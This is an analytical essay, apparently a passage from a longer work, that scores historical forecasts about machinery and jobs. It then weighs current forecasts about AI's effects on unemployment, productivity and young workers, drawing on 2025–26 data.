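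| Mill workers, 1830s–40s | worker | twelve hours' pay for ten hours' work | 1880 | R | R | – | W |
| Bootmakers, 1855–58 | worker | sewing machine will take their living | 1885–88 | P | – | – | P |
| Printers, c. 1890 | worker | Linotype will ruin most compositors | 1914 | P | W | – | P |
| Cotton manufacturers, 1780 | employers' advocate | great expansion of cotton | 1810 | R | – | – | R |
| Rasbotham, c. 1780 | employers' advocate | jennies will benefit weavers | 1810 | R | – | – | R |
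| Ure, 1835 | employers' advocate | new mule will replace most male spinners | 1865 | W | W | – | P |
| Senior, 1837 | employers' advocate | ten-hour day will ruin cotton | 1880 | W | W | – | W |
| Smith and Ricardo | economist | growth will leave most people no better off | 1914 | W | – | – | P |
| Malthus, 1803 | economist | population growth will slow in 3–4 decades | 1833–43 | P | – | P | W |
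| Barton, 1817 | economist | demand for labour need not keep pace with wealth | 1847; 1914 | P; P | – | – | P |
| Ricardo, 1819 | economist | machinery does not lessen demand for labour | 1849; 1914 | R; R | – | – | P |
| Sismondi, 1819 | economist | machinery that outruns demand impoverishes workers | 1849; 1914 | P; W | – | – | P |
| Say, 1819 | economist | brief job losses, then more jobs | 1849; 1914 | P; R | – | W | P |
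| Malthus, 1820 | economist | machinery helps labour if markets grow | 1850; 1914 | R; R | – | – | R |
| Ricardo, 1821 | economist | machinery often hurts labour until savings recover | 1851; 1914 | P; R | – | P | P |
| McCulloch, 1821 | economist | no machine can reduce demand for labour | 1851; 1914 | P; R | – | – | P |
| Malthus, 1820s | economist | population growth will slow in a century | 1920s | R | – | R | W |
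| Babbage, 1832 | economist | employers will pay for skill only where needed | 1862 | R | – | – | R |
| Babbage, 1835 | economist | substitutes will come before coal runs out | 1914 | R | – | R | P |
| Mill, 1848 | economist | machinery seldom hurts labour as a whole | 1878; 1914 | R; R | – | – | R |
| Jevons, 1865 | economist | check to progress within a century | 1965 | R | P | R | W |
| Newcomb, 1886 | economist | no general, permanent fall in wages | 1914 | R | – | – | – |
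| Wells, 1889 | economist | displaced labour will eventually find work | 1914 | R | – | – | R |
| Hadley, 1896 | economist | jobs grow where machinery improves most | 1914 | R | – | – | – |
| Mortimer, 1772 | writer | sawmills will exclude the labour of thousands | 1850s | R | – | – | P |
| Ogden, 1783 | writer | jennies will keep the weft | 1813 | W | – | – | W |
| Macaulay, 1830 | writer | Britain much richer in a century | 1930 | R | R | R | P |
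| Knight, 1831 | writer | machines create jobs in almost all trades | 1861 | P | – | – | P |
| Gaskell, 1833 | writer | labour will become nearly worthless | 1914 | W | W | – | P |
| Carlyle, 1839 | writer | change, peaceably or by violence | 1869 | R | – | – | P |
| George, 1879 | writer | poverty stays and the gulf widens | 1909 | P | – | – | W |
| Woollen committee, 1806 | official inquiry | no ground for alarm at present | 1836 | P | – | R | P |
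| Weavers' committee, 1811 | official inquiry | distress is temporary | 1841 | W | – | W | P |
| Emigration Committee, 1827 | official inquiry | revival will not restore weavers' work | 1857 | R | – | – | R |
| Factory commission, 1833 | official inquiry | two sets of children can cover a day | 1863 | R | – | – | R |
| Wright, 1886 | official inquiry | no room for growth like the last fifty years' | 1914 | W | W | – | W |
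| Hume, 1835 | politician | most weavers will soon find other work | 1865 | R | P | P | – |
| Bowring, 1835 | politician | power looms will take many more cloths | 1865 | R | – | – | R |
| Graham, 1844 | politician | wages will fall about 23 percent | 1880 | W | W | – | W |
| Ashley, 1844 | politician | wages will fall by a tenth at most | 1880 | W | P | – | P |
| Engels, 1845 | revolutionary | Corn Law repeal and the Charter by 1847 | 1847 | P | – | P | P |
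| Engels, 1845 | revolutionary | American industry will win within twenty years | 1865 | R | W | W | R |
| Engels, 1845 | revolutionary | unprecedented revolution by 1853 | 1853 | W | W | W | W |
| Marx, 1867 | revolutionary | absolute impoverishment | 1914 | W | – | – | P |
| Marx, 1867 | revolutionary | relative impoverishment | 1914 | P | – | – | P |
| Critics of railways, 1820s | unknown | nobody will need horses | 1850s | W | W | – | W |

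On the thirty-year grades, forecasters got the direction right 23 times, partly right 14 times and wrong 12 times. Only 12 forecasters had the mechanism right, and all 12 also had the direction right. The other 11 forecasts with the right direction had explanations that were flawed or too thin to grade.

Only 16 forecasts were definite enough to grade on the size of the effect, and 10 of those were wrong. All 10 overstated the loss or understated the growth. That may be partly because people who expected small losses had little reason to petition or write a book. Some people did make the opposite mistake, such as the London sawyers who never expected steam to cut ordinary timber, but they seldom left a record of it.

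### Different people answered different questions

An average for each type of forecaster would be misleading, because workers and economists rarely made predictions about the same subject. The next table divides the direction grades by subject. Each entry gives the number right, partly right and wrong, in that order, using thirty-year grades for the economists.

| | One trade or method | Work and wages in general | Factory hours | Long-run growth | Political change |
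|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2–3–0 | | 1–0–0 | | |
| Employers' advocates | 2–0–1 | | 0–0–1 | | |
| Economists | 1–0–0 | 6–5–0 | | 3–1–1 | |
| Writers | 1–0–1 | 0–2–1 | | 1–0–0 | 1–0–0 |
| Official inquiries | 1–1–1 | | 1–0–0 | 0–0–1 | |
| Politicians | 2–0–0 | | 0–0–2 | | |
| Revolutionaries | | 0–1–1 | | 1–0–0 | 0–1–1 |

Workers were never entirely wrong about the fate of their own trade. Official inquiries did worse, though the Emigration Committee of 1827 made one of the best forecasts in the debate.

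Economists did best on work and wages in general. Some of that success came from careful wording, such as Mill's "seldom" and Wells's "eventually". Marx and Gaskell qualified their forecasts less.

Among the politicians, Hume and Bowring were right about the decline of the handloom weavers, which was already under way when they described it. Graham and Ashley, who had to predict the effects of an untried law on working hours, were wrong.

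These differences are too small to prove much. About a quarter of all direction grades are W, so even if workers were no better than everyone else, a set of six forecasts would contain no W about one time in five. The 49 rows also come from only about forty people and groups, and a single judge chose and graded them knowing how things turned out. Some of the forecaster types are debatable, since the Yorkshire clothiers were small masters and Babbage was a mathematician.

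### Six habits of reasoning

Knowing a trade from the inside helped people judge what a machine could do. The croppers judged this correctly, while Ure, an outsider to spinning, did not. Inside knowledge was much less help in predicting how many people would still have work afterwards, and the Lancashire spinners and the printers both underestimated that number. Senior relied on employers' inside knowledge in 1837 and was still wrong.

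Extending a long trend worked well for living standards, and Macaulay, Newcomb, Wells and Hadley all made correct forecasts this way. But the forecast depended on how far back the trend went. In 1830, wages had been flat for thirty years, but the country had been getting richer for two centuries. Over six centuries, Clark's figures for builders show no lasting rise in wages. Macaulay used the two-century trend. Ricardo's pessimism about growth fits the six-century one, and it's hard to see how anyone in 1830 could have known which to trust. Extending trends failed for population and coal.

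Six forecasters relied heavily on a single precedent. Rasbotham used the flying shuttle and Bowring used the weavers of Dacca, and both were right. Say and Knight used printing and were partly right. The 1811 committee used the loom and Engels seems to have used France, and both were wrong. A precedent was most useful when it resembled the new case in the way that mattered, as Bowring's did.

Forecasts of an end state without a date were hard to refute, and 36 of the 49 rows have no grade for timing. Even a date can be generous if it is far enough away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the formula for the chance that something happens at least once in T years, if its chance in each year is f and the years are independent:

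chance = 1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has an 8 percent chance of happening within eight years, the time Engels gave his revolution, and a 63 percent chance within a century, the time Jevons gave the check to British progress. This may be why all three forecasts that looked about a century ahead were right on timing, while Engels, who looked two to twenty years ahead, was never better than partly right. He still deserves some credit for naming dates, because they allowed people to prove him wrong.

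Some forecasters also treated the list of useful human tasks as fixed. Gaskell subtracted the work he expected machines to take and concluded that little would be left for people. Wright made a similar mistake in 1886 when he assumed that opportunities for investment were limited to those he already knew. Most of the optimists ignored new occupations too, but new jobs only made their forecasts more likely to be right. The croppers correctly assumed that no new work would appear in their trade.

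Few forecasts failed because the forecaster assumed that laws would not change. Engels dismissed reform, but the main reforms came long after 1853. Senior, Graham and Ashley all based their forecasts on a new law and still misjudged its effects. The croppers had good reason to doubt that Parliament would protect them.

### Do the rankings depend on the wage figures?

Historians disagree about wages before 1840, so a different wage series might change the ranking. The table compares four positions on average real wages with the change from 1780 to 1840 and, separately, with the change from 1840 to 1900. It tests the positions rather than the people who held them, some of whom wrote after 1840. A rise of 12 percent in sixty years counts as little change.

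| Position | 1840, pessimistic (+12%) | 1840, optimistic (+47%) | 1900, pessimistic (+123%) | 1900, optimistic (+131%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages will fall (Gaskell; Marx on absolute impoverishment) | W | W | W | W |
| Wages will hardly change (Smith and Ricardo on growth) | R | W | W | W |
| Wages will clearly rise (Macaulay) | W | R | R | R |
| Machinery will not lower wages in general (Ricardo in 1819, Mill) | R | R | R | R |

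Forecasts of falling wages rank last in every column, while the modest claim that machinery would not lower wages holds in all of them. The order of the two middle positions, Smith and Ricardo's and Macaulay's, depends on which series is used for 1840, so nobody can say with confidence which better described the first sixty years. The question was settled by 1900.

Whether Marx was right about relative impoverishment depends on labour's share of income. He was right if the highest estimate for 1860 is correct, because the share had then fallen by 1900. If the lowest is correct, the share had risen and he was badly wrong, so the evidence supports calling him partly right at most.

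The choice of judging date affects more grades than the choice of wage series. It changes four economists' grades for direction in the full table, and an earlier date would have helped Ure and Wright.

### Were the fears of mass unemployment wrong?

In 2015 Mokyr and colleagues concluded that "predictions of widespread technological unemployment were, by and large, wrong". They pointed to the new occupations that machines created, and stressed that early machines could replace only a limited range of human activities. They also pointed out that working-class leaders complained of long hours in the mills, which would be surprising if the main problem was too little work. In an LSE blog post, the economists said that pessimists had a stronger case about wages than about unemployment.

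Later research has strengthened part of this verdict. Vipond's evidence that established bootmakers rarely lost their work fits it well, at least for men.

The hand spinners, who made up 8 percent of the British population around 1770, fit it badly. Schneider finds that by 1851 less than 1 percent of the population worked in factory jobs directly created by the new machines, and men and boys held more than half of those jobs. About 7.5 percent of the population would therefore have needed some other kind of work. Many women surely found it, and many had only ever spun part-time. But if half of the 700,000 spinners never replaced what they had lost, that would be 350,000 people, equal to about 7 percent of everyone with an occupation in 1801. The complaints about long hours came from people inside the factories, so they are little evidence of what happened to women in farming villages who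 had lost their spinning.

Schneider calls spinning an atypical case because it employed so many people and because output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

Some of the disagreement is about what "technological unemployment" means. In *What is Technological Unemployment?*, Küsters and Schneider (2025) read all 153 articles that used the term in twelve leading economics journals and found that most definitions were brief and imprecise. Some economists mean a rise in the national unemployment rate, while others mean the loss of work in one occupation. They also disagree about whether the loss has to last. Two economists can therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it shows technological unemployment.

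The 2015 verdict still looks right if the term means a lasting rise in joblessness across the whole workforce, though the evidence before 1870 is thin. But if it means that a large group lost its work and many members went decades without a proper replacement, it happened to the hand spinners. Few of the forecasts in the table predicted nationwide unemployment. Gaskell and Marx came closest, and both wrote after the spinners' losses had begun. The most serious mistake about unemployment was probably failing to notice it among women.

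Mokyr and colleagues' view of the Swing riots needs more revision. They thought historians had greatly exaggerated the part that fear of machines played in the riots, but Caprettini and Voth's later evidence from the parishes suggests it played a larger part than they thought.

### What Tetlock found about experts

Modern studies can avoid many of these problems by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the answers. In the 1980s and 1990s, Philip Tetlock ran tournaments that produced nearly 30,000 expert forecasts, according to *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. Each question had a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so he could compare the experts with random guessing. The experts did better than random guessing but struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. On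 leaders, policies and the economy, they also had trouble beating the simple rule of predicting that events would happen about as often as before.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked into the popular claim that expert accuracy fell towards chance within five years. He found that accuracy did fall, but by less than he had assumed from how people repeat the claim.

In a smaller, longer-range part of the project, Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes. After the last forecasts came due in 2022, Tetlock and colleagues scored them using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 percent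 gives 0.25.

Specialists in nuclear weapons averaged 0.034 on the nuclear questions, against 0.057 for everyone else. Always giving the average frequency of such events would have scored about 0.08. Events that the specialists rated more likely than not failed to happen 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others, so the specialists were not just predicting more events. On borders, specialists and everyone else scored about the same, at 0.097 and 0.092. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors about borders also grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

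That resembles the results of the workers and economists, whose knowledge helped on some questions and not on others. But the study used slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance, participants spent about a minute on each country, and the samples were tiny.

It also gives reason to be cautious about trusting forecasters who have been right so far. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent on average, compared with 13 percent for the others. The specialists scored better because no war came, but they would have scored worse if one had. Anyone who told Engels in 1845 that there would be no revolution was in the same position.

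### Scorings of later technology forecasts

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists graded their accuracy from 0 to 1, with part marks allowed, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about guns, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

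That is a good result, but the method favored the forecasters. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as real if one working system existed anywhere, even as an experiment. They also removed phrases such as "it is possible" from the forecasts and published two years before the forecasts fell due. They acknowledge that they did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted. The nineteenth-century table has the same gap, since it omits people who never thought about the hand spinners of Suffolk.

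Other studies that they cite got very different results:

| Forecasts | Years ahead | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1967, on computers and communications in 2000 | 33 | about 80% |
| 1967, on other technology in 2000 | 33 | under 50% |
| 1981, on mental health care | 30 | 72% (13 of 18) |
| Technology forecasts naming a year | up to 10 | 38–39% |
| Technology forecasts naming a year | 11 or more | 14% |

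The bottom two rows come from a 2013 study with a much stricter rule. The event had to happen within a margin of the year named, set at 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that year. If one reads Jevons as naming 1965, he would have had a margin of 1935 to 1995. British coal output peaked in 1913, so he would have failed for being too cautious. Much of the gap between 14 and 80 percent probably reflects what the judges required of a forecast, and most forecasters are weakest on dates.

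A more recent tournament compared specialists with "superforecasters", people who had already proved unusually accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 participants made in 2022 on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. Both overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated it in AI.

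## How much weight today's forecasts about AI and work deserve

Most forecasts about AI and work are for dates still in the future, so nobody can make a final judgment about them. Splitting a forecast into parts still shows what would have to happen for it to come true and how accurate it has been so far. Two famous claims from the 2010s are old enough to check.

### Radiologists and the 47 percent

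At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that software would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Hinton's advice implied that hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists, which was wrong. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and many had vacancies they could not fill. The *New York Times* reported that year that the Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. He told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

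Hinton did better on that narrower question, since programs came to match radiologists at spotting many specific conditions on a scan. But radiologists also advise on which scan to take, compare it with the patient's history and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Doctors also kept ordering more scans. Like Ure with the self-acting mule, Hinton saw a machine take over one demanding part of a job and assumed the rest would follow. As a forecast about jobs, his remark was wrong about direction and timing and partly right about mechanism.

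In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of computerization. They and other researchers judged whether computers could do the work in each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on ratings of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each needed.

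Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of jobs could technically be automated over "perhaps a decade or two". They did not predict how many jobs employers would actually automate, though people often cite the figure as a forecast that nearly half of jobs would disappear. That forecast would be doing very badly, because the number of Americans in work rose by more than 20 million between 2013 and 2026. Job numbers cannot refute the original estimate, because it covers only what is technically possible.

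The study's ranking of occupations is easier to test. It put the chance of computerization at about 4 percent for both writers and application software developers, on the assumption that creative work would stay hard for machines. Both occupations are now among the most exposed to AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, still call the study the standard baseline for classifying jobs by exposure.

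### Five forecasts that are still open

The most quoted recent warning came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in an interview published on 28 May 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrased him as saying that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. In the nearest direct quotation, he described a world in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". Axios presented this as one very possible scenario on his mind and gave no probability.

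The economist Daron Acemoglu made a much more modest forecast in 2024, about productivity. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* predicts "no more than a 0.66% increase in total factor productivity" over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His method multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each:

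4.6 percent of the economy's tasks × 14.4 percent average cost saving = 0.66 percent

The result depends heavily on those two inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains, and got gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, against about 0.07 for Acemoglu. His figure is also weak evidence about jobs, because a technology can put many people out of work while raising total output only slightly.

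Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, along with AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public, about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. The median member of each group expected annual growth of about 2.5 percent and only a small fall in labour force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work. Economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they expected unemployment of only 6 percent, but they expected participation to fall from 62.6 percent to 59.1 percent by 2030 and 55 percent by 2050, with AI causing about half of the decline.

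Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, disagreed with his chief executive in July 2026. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," he said, adding that he meant unemployment caused by AI (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*). This is the easiest of the five forecasts to check, since its one-year period ends in July 2027.

Ordinary workers are gloomier about their own jobs. A 2025 global survey cited in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) found that 57 percent of respondents expected AI to replace their current job, though the figure doesn't specify when. Americans asked about the whole economy gave milder answers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) found that the median US adult's expectations fitted a scenario in which cognitive employment falls by 4 percent and GDP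 rises by 8 percent by 2030.

### Jobs, pay and productivity in late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, far below Amodei's range. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and hourly wages had risen 3 percent in a year while prices rose 3.7 percent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, found that some economists saw full employment and others saw an economy with little hiring and few layoffs.

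Unemployment fell that month because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts participation at 61.8 percent. Retirement and lower immigration probably explain much of the decline. But someone who gives up looking for work does not count as unemployed, so a low unemployment rate could hide some displacement, as it would have hidden many of the hand spinners.

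The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and found no widespread job losses from AI. But from November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and there was no comparable gap among older workers.

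Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect than the payroll records. A Danish study described by Karger and colleagues found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. Evidence for an AI effect includes the fact that the American gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

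In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026, even when they included graduates who wanted a job but had stopped searching. This result and the first study's could both be true, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a shop is missing from the first study's exposed occupations but does not count as unemployed in the second.

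People who lost work to AI also seem to be a small minority so far. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov survey 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 percent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of American workers is about five million people, though employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million in an ordinary year. The survey can't count people who missed out on jobs that employers never advertised.

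Output per hour rose by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while real hourly compensation rose by 0.7 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Compensation includes benefits, which is one reason it did better than wages. Labour's share of output was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. These figures look like the start of another Engels' pause, but one year is very little evidence, and labour's share had been drifting down since about 2000. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI.

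| Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024: AI adds at most 0.66 percent to total factor productivity | 2034 | effect appears small so far |
| Amodei, 2025: unemployment of 10–20 percent | May 2026 to May 2030 | 4.0 percent |
| Workers worldwide, 2025: 57 percent expect AI to replace their current job | no date | about 3 percent of US workers report losing a job to AI |
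| Economists, 2025–26: participation falls only slightly | 2030 | 61.8 percent, down from 62.6 percent in 2025 |
| McCrory, 2026: AI will not noticeably raise unemployment | July 2027 | down from 4.2 percent in June to 4.0 percent |

### Weighing Amodei's warning step by step

Amodei's warning has all four parts that the scoring scheme grades. The direction is fewer entry-level white-collar jobs and higher unemployment. The size is a loss of half of those jobs and an unemployment rate of 10–20 percent. The timing is between May 2026 and May 2030. Axios sets out the mechanism: employers stop creating jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace their staff with AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves.

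The direction of his forecast looks partly right so far. Young workers in occupations exposed to AI have lost ground, but unemployment has not risen, even though the earliest date he gave for the rise has passed. The first stage of the mechanism fits the evidence on hiring quite well.

The simplest baseline for entry-level jobs is that the current trend continues. The gap for young workers grew by four percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030, which would be a very large effect but still well short of half. The gap also overstates job losses, since part of it comes from growth in other occupations. Entry-level jobs would therefore have to decline much faster for Amodei's figure to be right.

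The American unemployment rate has reached 10 percent in three episodes since 1948, in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020, or about once every 26 years. That frequency gives a baseline chance of 18 percent in any five-year period. High interest rates, a financial crisis and a pandemic caused those episodes, not technology, so 10 percent unemployment by 2030 would not by itself prove Amodei right.

To estimate the chance that AI does it, one can start from the economists' survey. The weights that follow are illustrative, and other people could reasonably choose different ones. Let *r* be the chance of the rapid scenario and *c* the chance that AI pushes unemployment to 10 percent if that scenario happens. Allow a 1 percent chance that AI does so anyway:

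chance = *r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × 0.01

The economists put *r* at 14 percent. They expected 6 percent unemployment in the rapid scenario, so 10 percent would surprise most of them. If we therefore assume that *c* is 20 percent, the result is 3.7 percent.

Amodei sees new models before the public does, and both superforecasters and specialists have recently underestimated AI progress. These are good reasons to raise *r*, and raising it to 30 percent brings the result to 6.7 percent. They are much weaker reasons to raise *c*, because inside knowledge of a machine did little to help nineteenth-century forecasters judge how much work would remain.

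His interests are mixed. A claim that AI can replace half of a company's junior staff is also an advertisement to employers, and he gave the interview after a day on stage promoting his company's products. But he also proposed a tax of perhaps 3 percent on AI companies' revenue, which would cost him money. McCrory works for the same company and reached a different conclusion, so their employer does not fully explain their conclusions. These considerations roughly cancel out, so the example leaves *c* at 20 percent.

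Amodei's statements have also varied, which is another reason not to treat the 2025 figures as a settled estimate. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 percent and become ten times as productive. Such a gain keeps everyone employed only if customers buy ten times as much. The following month he again warned of lasting job losses.

Finally, the estimate should take account of the evidence since May 2025. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance of seeing no rise in unemployment by now if his forecast is on course, and a 90 percent chance if it is not. The evidence then multiplies the odds by 0.56. The widening gap for young workers points the other way. If that was 80 percent likely with his forecast on course and 50 percent likely otherwise, it multiplies the odds by 1.6. Together they reduce the estimate from 6.7 percent to 6.0 percent.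 (This treats the two pieces of evidence as independent, which is only roughly true.)

The table shows the final estimate for other choices of *r* and *c*, with the same adjustment for recent evidence.

| Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 (*r*) | If *c* is 20 percent | If *c* is 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 14 percent | 3% | 7% |
| 30 percent | 6% | 14% |
| 60 percent | 11% | 28% |

Someone who agrees entirely with Amodei about the technology could therefore still think 10 percent unemployment unlikely. Karger and colleagues found that experts differed about long-run outcomes mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of how fast they expected AI to improve.

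Other parts of the warning deserve much more weight. It seems more likely than not that occupations exposed to AI will employ fewer young people in 2030 than in 2025, since this only requires an existing trend to continue. And even a 6 percent chance of mass unemployment would justify some preparation, just as people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that.

### How similar is AI to a power loom?

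Mokyr and his co-authors wrote in 2015 that the machines of the Industrial Revolution could not reason or read. AI now does both, so one of their main reasons for thinking the old fears were mistaken is no longer conclusive.

AI has spread faster than any nineteenth-century machine. Power looms took decades to displace handlooms, and mill owners had to buy, house and power each one. Nearly half of American workers were using AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release, according to surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. But using a tool is much easier than reorganizing a business around it, and Carollo and colleagues find that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The economists Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. Yet in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they expect growth of perhaps 4–5 percent over the next 10–15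 years, far below the 10 percent or more that many people in the industry predict.

The bigger difference is that AI affects a wider range of work at once. In 1851 the industries that machines had changed most employed only about one British worker in seven, while AI affects writing, programming, accounting, customer service and law. When machines took over weaving, the weavers' children could become clerks, but a displaced clerk today would find AI in many of the other offices that might hire her. McCrory points out that no occupation in the US Labor Department's database has all of its tasks done by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That is reassuring about the present but less so about 2030, because AI can do more and more tasks.

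Workers today have more protection than the handloom weavers did. Fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832, and unions were illegal until 1824. Americans can now vote, and most can claim unemployment insurance if they are laid off. But someone who has never had a job usually can't claim it, and only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union.

Acemoglu and Johnson think such institutions decide much of the outcome. They start from the difference between average and marginal productivity. A call centre might employ 100 people to answer 5,000 calls a day. If the owner installs software that handles 4,000 of them, 20 people can answer the rest. Output per worker rises fivefold, but another worker would add nothing unless more customers called, so the owner has no reason to hire or raise pay. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers gain from automation when it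 creates new tasks for them or increases demand for related work, and when they have enough bargaining power to claim a share.

MIT's research summary *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* warns that employers could use AI for surveillance as well as for replacing people, and recommends designing it to give workers new tasks. The lesson is sound, but the main example is shaky, because the summary blames the power loom for a fall in handloom weavers' wages before 1820 that was caused more by too many people entering the trade. That suggests a different risk from AI, that too many people may crowd into the work that remains, including jobs AI has not touched.

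New occupations are the hardest part of the comparison because nobody can list them in advance. Gaskell and Wright both went wrong by assuming that they could. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu says of the new tasks, "I don't think we know those yet". In the past, a new occupation nearly always meant work for people, since no machine could learn it. If AI can learn a new job as soon as someone invents it, new occupations may appear without creating much employment.

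### Is the past still a useful guide?

The historical record is useful mainly because its forecasters often failed for reasons that had little to do with the particular machines of their time. They overstated how much would change, mistook what a machine could do for what employers would do with it, and seldom allowed for growing demand. People who forecast the effects of AI can make all of these mistakes, and Hinton made at least one. The record also suggests looking for harm among young people entering work. English bootmaking lost its craftsmen mainly because young men stopped entering the trade, and recent American evidence likewise shows employers hiring fewer young people while keeping experienced staff.

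The counterargument is that the optimists were right only because of a condition that may not last. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that in earlier waves of mechanization "the generality of human capability" kept people employed and raised their wages. Each machine could do only one thing, so people could move to other work. Horses could not, so lorries ended their work after railways had increased it for seventy years.

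In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In their extreme scenario, it does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one cognitive worker in five is unemployed. The historical record is a good guide to the modest scenario but a poor one to the extreme scenario. It cannot show which is coming, because no earlier machine was a general replacement for human labour.

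History therefore deserves more weight in forecasts of the next few years than of the following decades, and in forecasts of how employers will behave than of how much work will remain. The nineteenth century would become a much less reliable guide if experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI began to lose ground as young workers have, or if employers gave newly invented jobs to AI from the start. Either change could appear in the data before unemployment rises.
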